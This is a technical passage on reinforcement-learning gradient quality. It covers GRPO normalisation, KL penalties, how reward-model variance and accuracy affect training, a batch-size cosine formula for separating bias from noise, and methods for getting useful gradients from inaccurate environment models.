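With groups of 8, a prompt that the policy almost never solves gets only 1.4 times the weight of one that it solves half the time, which is still just enough to reverse the sum of g₁ and g₂ above. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that at a pass rate of 0.05, a group of 8 gives a prompt only 54% of the weight that a large group would, and that reaching 95% would take a group of 69.

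The extra weight also doesn't let hard prompts dominate training, because their true gradients tend to be small. In the simplest case, where a prompt has one parameter and ∇p = p(1 − p), a prompt with p = 0.5 has 25 times the true gradient of one with p = 0.01, and still has 5 times as much after the large-group weighting. Bay and Yearick estimated that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, the division raised the share of the gradient that comes from extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

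Dr. GRPO, the variant without the division, gives every prompt the same weight, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) confirms for right-or-wrong rewards. Dropping the division also makes the gradient smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when only one response in a group is correct, the advantages are nearly 3 times smaller without the division for groups of 8, and up to 10 times smaller for groups of 64 to 128. Adam can compensate for the part of that change common to all prompts, but not for the differences between prompts.

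Davis and Recht doubt that the choice matters much. For a single prompt, raising 2 arcsin √p is the same task as raising p. For many prompts, a policy flexible enough to solve them all maximizes both objectives by always answering correctly. They compare the dispute to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where neither is best for every task, and they see no reason to prefer any transformation of p to p itself. Their argument applies to the end of training with a sufficiently flexible policy. A policy that cannot solve every prompt has to trade some against others, and the weights determine which ones it gives up. Training only on a model's correct responses favors prompts with low pass rates even more strongly, because it approximately maximizes log p, which gives a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 a weight of 100.

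### Rewards other than right and wrong

The guarantee for each prompt fails when rewards can take more than two values. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses, each with its own parameter and a probability of one third, and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The true gradient is (−4, −1, 5)/9. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so the expected gradient becomes (−2, 0, 2)/9, which is only 11 degrees from the true direction.

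Uneven probabilities can make it much worse. Let the rewards be 0, 0.001 and 1, and the probabilities 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. The first two responses are almost equally bad, and the third is good but rare. The true gradient makes both bad responses less likely and the good one more likely:

g = (−0.0032, −0.0067, 0.0099).

With groups of two, the normalised gradient is

ĝ = (−0.21, 0.20, 0.0099).

Most pairs with different rewards consist of the two bad responses, and the division gives the difference of 0.001 between them as much weight as the difference between bad and good. As a result, ĝ is 99 degrees from the gradient of the expected reward, so a small step along ĝ lowers the expected reward even when there is only one prompt.

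Wei and colleagues measured how much the factors vary in practice. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of at most 16, any group that contains both kinds of response has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, which limits the factor. Continuous rewards have no such minimum. In a task where the policy swings up a pendulum in 25 actions, the 95th percentile of the groups' standard deviations was 22 times the 5th percentile early in training and 657 times by the end. Starting positions where the policy's actions made little difference got as much weight as those it could learn the most from, and the version with the division did worse at larger batch sizes. With episodes of only 5 actions, the ratio reached 300,000, but the division did no harm because the smallest batches were enough for such an easy task. In the other settings, including a simulated running robot, the ratio was at most about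 3 and the two versions scored almost the same.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

The length of the reward gradient also matters when training adds it to something else. Engineers often penalise a language model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, where β now stands for the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises expected reward minus this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

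π_ref × exp(reward/β).

Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy picks each half the time, and β = 0.5. The final policy picks the better response with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. If random error in the verifier multiplies both rewards by 0.4 on average, as some kinds do, that probability falls to e^0.8/(e^0.8 + 1) = 0.69. The ranking is still correct, but the policy stays much closer to the reference. Raising β from 0.5 to 1.25 would have the same effect.

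Adam does not correct this error, because the factor scales only one of the two terms and so changes the direction of their sum. If θ is the logarithm of the odds of the better response, the gradient of the penalised objective is p(1 − p)(1 − 0.5θ) with the right rewards and p(1 − p)(0.4 − 0.5θ) with the shrunken ones. The two gradients have the same sign at the start of training, where θ is 0. Between θ = 0.8 and θ = 2 their signs differ, and the shrunken rewards make the better response less likely when it should still become more likely. An engineer who knows the factor can recover the intended policy by multiplying β by it.

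In GRPO this factor varies from prompt to prompt. The usual objective divides the rewards by their standard deviation and then adds the KL penalty, so, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out, the division rescales the reward but not the penalty. With large groups, the effective β is half its nominal value on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 and a tenth at a pass rate of 0.01. Including the penalty in the reward before the division scales both together. Some training runs avoid the issue by omitting the penalty, as Wei and colleagues did in their language-model experiments.

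### Signals too weak to learn from

Scaling up a gradient that is too short also scales up its noise. Suppose a policy's response earns reward 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and training subtracts the average reward p as a baseline. In the one-parameter case, a success contributes (1 − p)² to the gradient estimate and a failure contributes p². At p = 0.5 both contribute 0.25, so the estimate has no noise. At p = 0.01 a success contributes 0.98 and a failure 0.0001, and the noise scale ν is 97. Training then needs about a hundred trials for the signal to match the noise, roughly as many as it takes to see one success. Multiplying the rewards by ten leaves ν at 97.

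Optimisers that discard the gradient's length can turn a weak gradient into an error of direction. When ĝ is almost entirely noise, a normalised step is still full length but points in a nearly random direction. Adam limits the damage somewhat, because averaging recent gradients shrinks m but not √v. With pure noise and the usual settings, its typical step for each parameter is about a quarter of the learning rate α.

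GRPO gets no gradient from a group whose responses all earn the same reward. At p = 0.01, this happens in 92% of groups of 8. Bay and Yearick put the average on Big-Math at 44% for groups of this size.

Learned rewards can be too weak even when they rank every response correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by measuring a reward model's accuracy and its reward variance. Accuracy is the fraction of response pairs the model ranks correctly. Reward variance is the variance of its scores over the current policy's responses to a prompt, and it is low when the model gives similar scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce.

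Razin and colleagues first proved a minimum time for training to raise the expected reward by a given amount. This time is proportional to the average reward variance at the start, raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold lower variance makes it ten times longer. The minimum applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores. Earlier work had shown that the gradient is small when the variance is low. Razin and colleagues showed that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins.

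A second theorem covers policies with a separate parameter for every response. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which it rises much faster. The inaccurate model gives one good response a high score and all the others much lower scores, so its ranking of the others hardly matters. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, because a model may score one policy's likely responses far apart but not another's.

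The theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Under those assumptions, merely shrinking all the rewards slows training, and Adam would largely undo that. The experiments are more informative because Razin and colleagues first put all the reward models on a common scale. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a method that uses the average reward of the other responses as its baseline and does not divide by the standard deviation. An existing high-quality reward model served as the true reward. They trained five new reward models on its rankings, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own responses. A sixth kept the true ranking of every response but moved their scores closer together.

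| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, no pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True ranking, reduced separation | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with reduced separation raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The learned models' gains later levelled off, and with long enough training the true reward can fall. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These figures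 come from a few reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but have reduced separation, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

An error in direction may also have contributed to the slow training. With more than two responses, a correct ranking does not guarantee a correct direction, as the example with rewards of 0, 0.001 and 1 shows. Compressing the differences unevenly could have changed the gradient's direction as well as shortened it.

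In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling the rewards did not change these trends. They suggest sampling more responses per prompt, or training reward models to leave larger gaps between good and bad responses. Another option is to choose prompts on which the rewards vary more. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) proved that the length of a prompt's GRPO gradient is at most a constant times √(p(1 − p)) when rewards are right-or-wrong. They trained a small second network to predict this quantity for each problem and selected the problems with the highest predictions. With this method, five language models trained on a collection of more than 3 million mathematics problems reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer updates, on the same number of processors.

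High variance does not help if the rewards are wrong. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. The reward model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest increase in its own scores, but because it was inaccurate, this did not lead to a higher true reward.

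## Measuring how far a gradient points from the true one

A reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores are fairly easy to compute, but neither gives the angle between the training gradient ĝ and the true gradient g. Finding that angle requires a second, better estimate of g for the same policy. Wei and colleagues made such estimates to compare GRPO with PPO, which they trained with a critic. Their method also shows how much of the angle comes from bias and how much from noise.

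### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy at a checkpoint, along with any critic or reward model. The true gradient changes with every update, so both gradients must belong to the same parameters.
2. Run the frozen policy a very large number of times, score every trajectory with the trusted reward, and compute the policy gradient without bootstrapping from a critic. This is the reference gradient.
3. Draw fresh trajectories and compute ĝ exactly as training would, for many separate batches at each of several batch sizes. Take the cosine of each batch gradient with the reference.
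4. Average the batch gradients. The cosine between this average and the reference shows the bias, and the scatter of the batches around their average shows the noise.

The trajectories in step 3 have to be new, because two gradients computed from the same trajectories share noise and look more alike than they are.

Wei and colleagues applied this to two simulated tasks: Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, where it controls a running robot. At each checkpoint they picked 256 starting states and ran the policy 8,192 times from each, for about 2.1 million trajectories in total. They then split the trajectories in half and computed a gradient from each half. The cosine between the two gradients was never below 0.986. If two such gradients have cosine r, their average has a cosine of about √(2r/(1 + r)) with the gradient that unlimited trajectories would give, so the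 reference gradient's cosine with that ideal gradient was at least about 0.996.

### Why more data cannot raise the ceiling

Let μ be the average of ĝ over unlimited trajectories, and from here on let c be the cosine between μ and g, which Wei and colleagues call the alignment. A batch of B trajectories gives μ plus some noise. The noise averages to zero, so the part of the batch gradient that lies along g is c|μ| on average. But noise still makes the vector longer. Its average squared length is

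|μ|² + V/B = |μ|²(1 + ν/B),

where V is the variance of a single trajectory's estimate and ν is the noise scale, V/|μ|². Dividing the part along g by the typical length gives

expected cosine ≈ c/√(1 + ν/B).

When B is much smaller than ν, this is roughly c√(B/ν), so quadrupling the batch size doubles the cosine. When B equals ν, the cosine is 71% of c. As B grows further, the cosine approaches c, because a larger batch makes the estimate of μ more precise but doesn't change the angle between μ and g. With c = 0.6, even the estimate from an infinite batch would be 53 degrees away from the true gradient. Raising c requires a different estimator or a better learned signal.

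The formula also gives a simple way to separate bias from noise. Squaring and inverting it gives

1/cos² ≈ 1/c² + (ν/c²)(1/B),

so a plot of 1/cos² against 1/B should be a straight line. Its intercept gives c, and its slope then gives ν.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) introduced the noise scale to predict how large a batch is worth using. Under the simplifying assumption that the objective curves equally in all directions, the paper found that the best possible step with an unbiased gradient gains 1/(1 + ν/B) of what a noiseless step would. This fraction is the square of the cosine formula with c = 1, which is consistent with the earlier result that the guaranteed gain falls with cos² φ. In tasks from image classification to the video game Dota 2, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude,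 and it grew during training.

The cosine formula is approximate because it divides by a typical length instead of the actual length of each batch gradient. Wei and colleagues prove that its error is at most the standard deviation of the squared length divided by the mean squared length. This bound is weak when a few trajectories dominate the batch. In *Trust What Repeats*, Dang and Edelkamp (2026) studied a humanoid robot controller that learns by differentiating through a learned model of its environment. About 0.5% of the simulated trajectories, or about 22 in a batch of 4,096, held 96% of the total squared gradient length.

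### When a biased gradient is the better one

Suppose a critic gives one estimator less noise but more bias than another. The biased estimator points closer to g in small batches and the other one does in large batches. Setting their expected cosines equal gives the batch size at which they change places,

B* = (c₂²ν₁ − c₁²ν₂)/(c₁² − c₂²),

where estimator 1 has the higher alignment. The following inputs are invented. Let the estimator with a critic have c = 0.6 and ν = 500, and let the one without have c = 0.95 and ν = 4,000. Then

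B* = (0.36 × 4,000 − 0.9025 × 500)/(0.9025 − 0.36) ≈ 1,820.

| Batch size B | Expected cosine with the critic | Expected cosine without it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 256 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 1,820 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4,096 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 65,536 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| no limit | 0.60 | 0.95 |

With 256 trajectories, a short step along the biased gradient gains about one and a half times as much as a step of the same length along the less biased one. The less biased gradient would need about 625 trajectories to match that gain. If the formula gives zero or a negative number, the better-aligned estimator gains more at every batch size. If the two alignments are nearly equal, B* can be so large that the estimators gain almost the same amount at any practical batch size.

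### What the measurements found

Wei and colleagues estimated c and ν from 128 batches of 65,536 trajectories at each checkpoint and used the formula to predict the cosine at six smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. It was largest in Pendulum at the smallest batch size, 16, where it reached 0.047.

The experiments compared three versions of PPO that bootstrap heavily, moderately and lightly. In long episodes, these versions give the estimate that uses only real rewards a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51, respectively, at the first action. From update 500 onwards in HalfCheetah, all three had lower alignment than GRPO, and the version that bootstraps heavily lost more alignment as training continued. PPO had a lower noise scale than GRPO in 66 of 90 comparisons, so it often, but not always, traded more bias for less noise.

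Lengthening episodes from 5 actions to 200 raised GRPO's noise scale from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. At a noise scale of 4,032, even if the gradient is perfectly aligned with the true one on average, an estimate from a batch of 256 has an expected cosine of only 0.24, and one from a batch of 1,024 only 0.45. Noise grows with episode length partly because each action adds its own random score to the gradient estimate. These scores are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, while the episode still ends in a single reward between 0 and 1.

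The same work includes more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. One group of language models solved mathematics problems in a single response, and the other carried out command-line tasks over up to 64 turns. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO outscored PPO, or the result at the largest batch tested if it never did.

| Task | Actions per episode | Heavy bootstrapping | Moderate | Light |
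|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | 256 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | 65,536 | tie | tie |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,096 | tie | PPO ahead |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | tie | PPO ahead | PPO ahead |
| Mathematics | – | 1,024 | tie | tie |
| Command line | – | not tested | tie | tie |

As expected from the formula, GRPO catches up as batches grow, it needs larger batches to do so where the noise scale is higher, and heavily bootstrapped PPO loses its lead first. On mathematics tasks, the best version of PPO led by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. On command-line tasks, it led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. PPO can save a lot of compute when batches are small. On command-line tasks, moderately bootstrapped PPO with batches of 128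 matched GRPO with batches of 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342.

The last HalfCheetah row fits less well. With a noise scale of 4,032, GRPO's gradient should have a cosine of about 0.97 at the largest batch size, 65,536, so PPO's cosine could be at most about 0.03 higher. PPO still outperformed GRPO. Either the noise scale was higher in those runs than at the measured checkpoints, a small advantage in direction adds up over 5,000 updates, or PPO's lead has another cause.

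For language models, the evidence that the cosine formula agrees with training is indirect, because Wei and colleagues tested the formula only in the control tasks. They measured compressed gradients in mathematics only to check how many responses to sample per prompt. Their language-model training also used AdamW, a close relative of Adam, and some data from slightly older policies, both of which weaken the link between the cosine and the gain from a step.

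The procedure can also isolate error that comes from the critic. *IADD-TR* (2026) tested a correction meant to make critics more accurate about rarely tried actions. It froze policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, at six points in training and fitted two critics to the same data, one with the correction and one without. Both critics' gradients and the reference used the same states and actions, differing only in the values that weighted the scores. Chance in the sampled actions therefore affected all three gradients alike, and the cosine mainly reflected the critic's errors. The correction raised the cosine from 0.728 to 0.771 early in training and from 0.918 to 0.928 at the end. The reference used only 32 trajectories per state, so its noise probably lowered all four figures somewhat.

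### Gradient quality at ordinary batch sizes

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues had already compared training gradients with a much better estimate of the true gradient. They used PPO and TRPO, an older method that also limits how far each update moves the policy. On their hardest task, a simulated walking figure called Humanoid, they computed the better estimate from ten million state-action pairs, while each training update used about 2,000. At that sample size, the cosine between the two gradients was low, and sometimes zero or negative. It was lower on harder tasks and later in training, yet the agents kept improving.

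The cosine formula helps explain this. A gradient with an average cosine of 0.1 gains a tenth as much per short step as the true gradient would, and training takes many steps. The 2,000 pairs also contained less information than 2,000 independent pairs would, because they came from far fewer trajectories.

Ilyas and colleagues computed their reference gradient with the same formula as training, including the critic's advantage estimates, so their cosines measure noise but not the critic's bias. In a second experiment, which could detect bias, they moved the policy along its update direction and measured the true reward at each point. Late in training, PPO's steps often lowered the true reward while raising the surrogate objective, which PPO maximizes in place of the true reward. This happened even when they computed the steps from far more data than usual, so noise alone does not explain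 it.

### Partial measurements in language models

Estimating a reference gradient from 2.1 million trajectories takes a lot of compute for a language model. One of Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, with batches of 1,024, generated about 820,000 responses in total. A single reference gradient would need more than two and a half times as many.

The noise scale is much cheaper, because it needs no reference. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) estimates it during training by splitting each batch into m equal parts with gradients gᵢ and average ḡ. It then computes

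N = (B/m) × Σ|gᵢ − ḡ|²/(m − 1) and S = |ḡ|² − N/B,

and takes ν ≈ N/S. The subtraction is necessary because noise makes |ḡ|² too large by N/B on average. If B is far below ν, S is a small difference between two large numbers and can even be negative, so it is better to average N and S over many steps before dividing. With GRPO, all responses to a prompt should stay in the same part, since they share a baseline.

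The gradient's length also gives some information about how noisy it is. If the gradient is almost all noise, its length falls in proportion to B^(−1/2) as the batch size B grows. In language-model training with PPO, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found an exponent of −0.471 for batches between 256 and 2,048. By the length formula above, this corresponds to a noise scale about 16 times the batch size and a cosine of at most 0.24. These figures are rough because runs with different batch sizes train different policies.

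Cosines are hard to measure in language models, and a single estimate from a few dozen responses is unreliable. Yang and colleagues computed the cosine between each training problem's gradient and the gradient of a validation set, then repeated the calculation with new responses. The correlation between the two sets of cosines was 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512.

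It is better to spread a fixed number of responses over many prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found that one response to each of many prompts gave a less variable gradient than eight responses to each of an eighth as many prompts. Wei and colleagues concentrated their trajectories on 256 starting states, which gives a precise reference gradient for those states but not necessarily for others.

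### Limits of the cosine

The reference gradient is only as accurate as the reward used to compute it. If a flawed verifier scores both the reference and the training batches, it can bias both gradients in the same direction, so their cosine can be close to 1 while both point away from g. Zhu and colleagues measured disagreement among several critics, which requires no trusted reward but does not detect errors the critics share.

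The cosine also depends on how the engineer expresses the parameters. The earlier pair g = (3, 4) and ĝ = (3, −4) has a cosine of −0.28. Measuring the first parameter in units ten times larger leaves the policy unchanged but multiplies the first entry of each gradient by ten. The gradients become (30, 4) and (30, −4), and their cosine rises to 0.97. A small step along ĝ lowers J in the old units but raises it in the new ones, because the same update rule now moves the first parameter much further.

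Adam rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, so the cosine with the raw gradient may not describe the step that training takes. Computing the cosine between g and the actual change in the parameters is safer. Ilyas and colleagues also did this, and their results held. McCandlish and colleagues tried computing the noise scale from gradients rescaled as Adam does, with mixed results.

The difference can decide whether an update works. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) trained small language models that produce a whole response at once by gradually refining random noise. It computed the gradient by differentiating a critic's score through the model. On Game24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, gradients from two halves of 2,048 responses had a cosine similarity of 0.97. This only showed that the gradient was repeatable, so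 the paper also tested one step along a gradient computed from 1,024 responses and counted how many new puzzles the model solved.

The model solved 43% of the puzzles before the step. With AdamW's rescaling, a step half as long as the total distance covered in training raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points. An equally long step along the raw gradient reduced it to zero. More than 90% of the raw gradient's squared length lay in 1% of the parameters, so the raw step moved those parameters much too far. This one-step test needs a trusted reward but no reference gradient, so it is a practical substitute when a full measurement takes too much compute.

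A good gradient step also does not guarantee a good training run. In the same work, two critic designs gave gradients with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.90 to each other on Game24, and no measurement at a fixed policy separated the designs. Yet the policies trained with them solved 51.2% and 58.2% of the puzzles. Conversely, *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) repeated the measurement of Ilyas and colleagues and found that on Reacher, a simulated arm, the agents that learned better had less accurate gradients. This may be because learning changes how hard the gradient is to estimate.

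The learned signal can also fail later, as the policy moves away from the data the signal was learned from. Training with a frozen Game24 critic helped at first. But between iterations 250 and 1,500, the critic's score on the training batch rose from about 3 to over 80, while the true success rate fell from 78% to zero. Refitting the critic after every policy update prevented the collapse. A cosine measured at one checkpoint can go out of date within a few hundred updates, so an engineer has to repeat the measurement as the policy changes.

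## Getting a usable direction from an inaccurate model of the environment

Engineers usually judge a learned model of the environment by how well it predicts the next state, but the policy gradient also depends on how the prediction changes when the action changes. If the system is deterministic and the reward r depends only on the state, the true gradient is

g = Σₜ ∇r(sₜ) · dsₜ/dθ.

The first factor depends on where the trajectory goes, and the second depends on how a change in the policy would shift the trajectory. A model can predict one accurately but not the other.

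Suppose the true next state is s′ = s + a and the policy picks the action a = θs. From s = 1 with θ = −0.5, one step leads to s′ = 0.5. If the reward is −½s′², the gradient is −s′ times the derivative of s′ with respect to the action.

| Model of s′ | Predicted s′ | Derivative | Gradient from the model alone | Gradient with the real s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s + a (correct) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
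| s + a − 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| −a | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model s + a − 2 is always wrong by 2, and its gradient has the wrong sign, but replacing its prediction with the real next state makes the gradient exact. The model −a predicts the next state perfectly but gives the opposite of the true gradient. Replacing its prediction with the real next state changes nothing, because the two are the same.

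Training could easily produce the model −a, because this policy always picks a = −0.5s. Both s + a and −a then equal 0.5s in every state it visits, so the two models fit its data equally well, no matter how much is collected. Adding some randomness to the actions would make their predictions differ. *IADD-TR* describes the same problem for a self-driving car that accelerates near its starting point and brakes near its destination. A model trained on that car's data may associate braking with large gains in position.

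### Real trials for the outcome, a model for the change

Abbeel, Quigley and Ng (2006), in *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning*, used real trials to evaluate the policy and an approximate model only to suggest local changes. University of Washington's *Iterative Learning Control*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, compares this to target shooting. Someone whose first shot lands to the left aims further right next time, without needing to know how strong the wind is. The algorithm starts from the policy that is best according to the model f̂ and repeats three steps:

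1. Run the policy on the real system and record the states and actions.
2. At each time t, add a constant to the model so that it reproduces the recorded next state. The corrected model is f̂(s, a) + [sₜ₊₁ − f̂(sₜ, aₜ)].
3. Differentiate the total reward through the corrected model by backpropagation, and move θ along the result.

The constants have no effect on the model's derivatives. They only ensure that the algorithm evaluates the derivatives and the reward along the real trajectory instead of an imagined one. The last column of the table does the same for a single step.

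The method assumes deterministic dynamics, because the constants reproduce the trajectory only if the same actions always lead to the same states. Its guarantee concerns derivatives alone. If the model's derivatives with respect to the state and the action are each within ε of the true ones, then

|ĝ − g| ≤ Kε,

where K depends on the length of the task, the size of the rewards and other properties of the problem. The guarantee sets no limit on the prediction error. The model s + a − 2 has ε = 0 and gives an exact gradient, while −a has a derivative error of 2.

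With an exact line search, which moves to the best policy along ĝ at each step, the algorithm converges to a region where the true gradient's length is at most a small multiple of Kε. Only the direction of ĝ matters, because the line search chooses the step size. Since Kε does not shrink during training, ĝ can still point against the true gradient near an optimum. According to the lecture notes, the policy tends in practice to oscillate there without converging.

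Abbeel and colleagues report near-optimal performance on real systems with only a crude model and a few real trials. In one task, a radio-controlled car had to follow a set path, but the threading of the carpet made it drift from the path planned with a linear model. The line search adds real trials because finding the best step along ĝ requires trying several policies on the real system.

### Keeping only the sign of each effect

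Even approximate derivatives can be hard to obtain. Kolter and Ng (2009) observed in *Policy search via the signed derivative* that it is often easy to guess the direction in which a control affects later states. For example, a driver knows that steering left moves the car left, even without knowing by how much.

By the chain rule, the true gradient is

g = Σₜ Σₖ ∇r(sₜ) · (∂sₜ/∂aₖ) · (∂aₖ/∂θ),

where k runs over the actions before time t. The states come from a real trial, and the engineer knows how the reward depends on the state and how the policy's actions depend on θ. The only unknown is ∂sₜ/∂aₖ, the effect of an earlier action on a later state. The signed derivative replaces it with a fixed matrix S, whose entries are +1, −1 or 0, so the update is

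θ_new = θ_old + α Σₜ Σₖ ∇r(sₜ) · S · (∂aₖ/∂θ).

Kolter and Ng report that this method beat standard estimators based on random sampling and could match the gradient from a true model. *Learning and Control with Inaccurate Models* (Kolter, 2010), the thesis that includes this work, describes tests on one simulated task and two real robots. In the simulation, a two-link arm followed a set path, with costs averaged over 20 runs. A radio-controlled car learned to follow a path after about 20 seconds of driving, and the quadruped robot LittleDog learned to jump in order to climb three large steps.

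A model can have the correct sign for every effect of a control and still give a gradient with the wrong sign. Suppose a control affects two state variables. A unit increase in the first raises the reward by 3, and a unit increase in the second lowers it by 1. If the control raises the first variable by 0.1 and the second by 1, the true gradient is 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 1 = −0.7. Replacing both effects with +1 gives 3 − 1 = 2, which has the wrong sign. As with GRPO's conflicting prompts, the error arises because opposing terms are scaled by different amounts. The signs of the effects also have to stay the same throughout the task. For example, steering left turns a car's heading left when it drives forwards but right when it reverses.

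### Correcting a learned model with recorded data

Fröhlich and colleagues extended the 2006 method to random environments and learned models. Their on-policy corrections start from a recorded trajectory with states ŝₜ and actions âₜ, and use the learned model f̃ only to predict how a different state or action would change the outcome:

sₜ₊₁ = ŝₜ₊₁ + f̃(sₜ, aₜ) − f̃(ŝₜ, âₜ).

For a single trajectory, this formula is the corrected model of Abbeel and colleagues with its terms rearranged. Sampling from many recorded trajectories also preserves the environment's randomness, because each recorded ŝₜ₊₁ contains real noise. If the policy repeats the recorded actions, the two model terms cancel and the formula returns the real trajectory, however inaccurate the model is.

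With a deterministic policy and enough recorded data, the correction removes all error in the predicted return of the current policy. With a stochastic policy, the upper bound on this error grows exponentially with trajectory length. The correction doesn't fix the model's response to new actions in either case, so it cannot help with the model −a in the table.

An example in the paper's Appendix C.3 shows that an almost correct model can give a gradient with the wrong sign. The true system is s′ = s + a, starting at 1, and the policy again picks a = θs. The goal is to bring the state to zero, and the reward exp(−(s/0.05)²) is negligible unless the state is close to zero. Each step multiplies the state by 1 + θ, so the best θ is −1. Under the model s′ = (1 + Δ)s + a, the best θ is −1 − Δ. The true gradient and the model's gradient have opposite signs between these two values and the same sign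 everywhere else.

A model error of Δ = 0.001 therefore reverses the gradient only for θ between −1.001 and −1, where the policy is already almost optimal. An error of 0.5 reverses it everywhere between −1.5 and −1. With the correction, the same error reverses it only between about −1.23 and −1.1. The correction helps because it evaluates the reward at the real states, but it still uses the model's inaccurate derivatives. Fröhlich and colleagues also note that the corrected gradient can have the wrong sign.

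They then added the correction to MBPO, a widely used method that trains a policy on short simulated trajectories. The correction made little difference across four robot-control tasks in the simulator MuJoCo. They also tested versions of the same tasks in another simulator, PyBullet, which start from more varied states. On these, their implementation of MBPO made little or no progress without the correction but learned good policies with it.

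On a pole-balancing task, training without the correction failed when the state gave the sine and cosine of the pole's angle instead of the angle itself. The model's simulated trajectories contained impossible cosines greater than 1. The correction relies on data from recent policies, so it suits gradual policy changes better than wide exploration.

### Training the model for an accurate gradient

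The methods so far take the model as given, but two other papers change how it is trained. The usual training method, maximum likelihood, fits the model to give the observed transitions the highest probability. It weights every transition equally, including those in situations where the policy has nothing to learn.

D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, gave more weight to the transitions that matter for the policy gradient. Their method, GAMPS, takes states and actions from real trajectories and uses the learned model p̂ only to estimate the values Q. It chooses the model that maximises

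Σₜ ωₜ log p̂(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ), with ωₜ = γᵗ ρₜ Σₗ |∇log π(aₗ|sₗ)|,

summed over the recorded trajectories, where l runs from 0 to t. The factor γᵗ gives later transitions less weight. The ratio ρₜ gives more weight to trajectories that the current policy is more likely to produce than the policy that collected the data. The last factor adds up the lengths of the policy's scores so far. If the policy has been deterministic up to time t, with no tendency to change its actions, those scores are zero and the transition gets no weight.

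D'Oro and colleagues tested the weights in a small grid world with two areas, where the same action moves the agent in different directions. The model had to predict each move from the action alone, so it could not be right in both areas. In the lower area the policy was deterministic, so only the upper area mattered for the gradient. They trained each model on 1,000 trajectories and averaged the results over 10 runs:

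| Training method | Correct predictions | Squared error in Q | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 76.5% | 11.8 | 0.449 |
| GAMPS | 35.7% | 633.8 | 1.000 |

The model that predicted better gave a gradient 63 degrees from the true one, while the GAMPS model was wrong on most transitions but gave the right direction. D'Oro and colleagues designed this environment to suit their method, with an upper area that the simple model could represent perfectly. But GAMPS also reached higher average returns than the other methods in a minigolf simulation with 50 recorded trajectories and on a simulated swimming robot with 100. The swimmer's model was a neural network with far more capacity.

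Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2021), in *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, put the gradient error into the loss directly. Their method, PAML, trains the model to minimise

|∇J − ∇Ĵ|²,

where ∇J comes from real trajectories and ∇Ĵ from the model. In the version they analyse, the model generates the states and a critic trained on real data supplies the values. Another version takes the states from real data and the values from the model, as GAMPS does. In a small environment with a finite number of states, PAML outperformed conventional training when the model's capacity was limited. Abachi and colleagues call their results on standard benchmarks promising.

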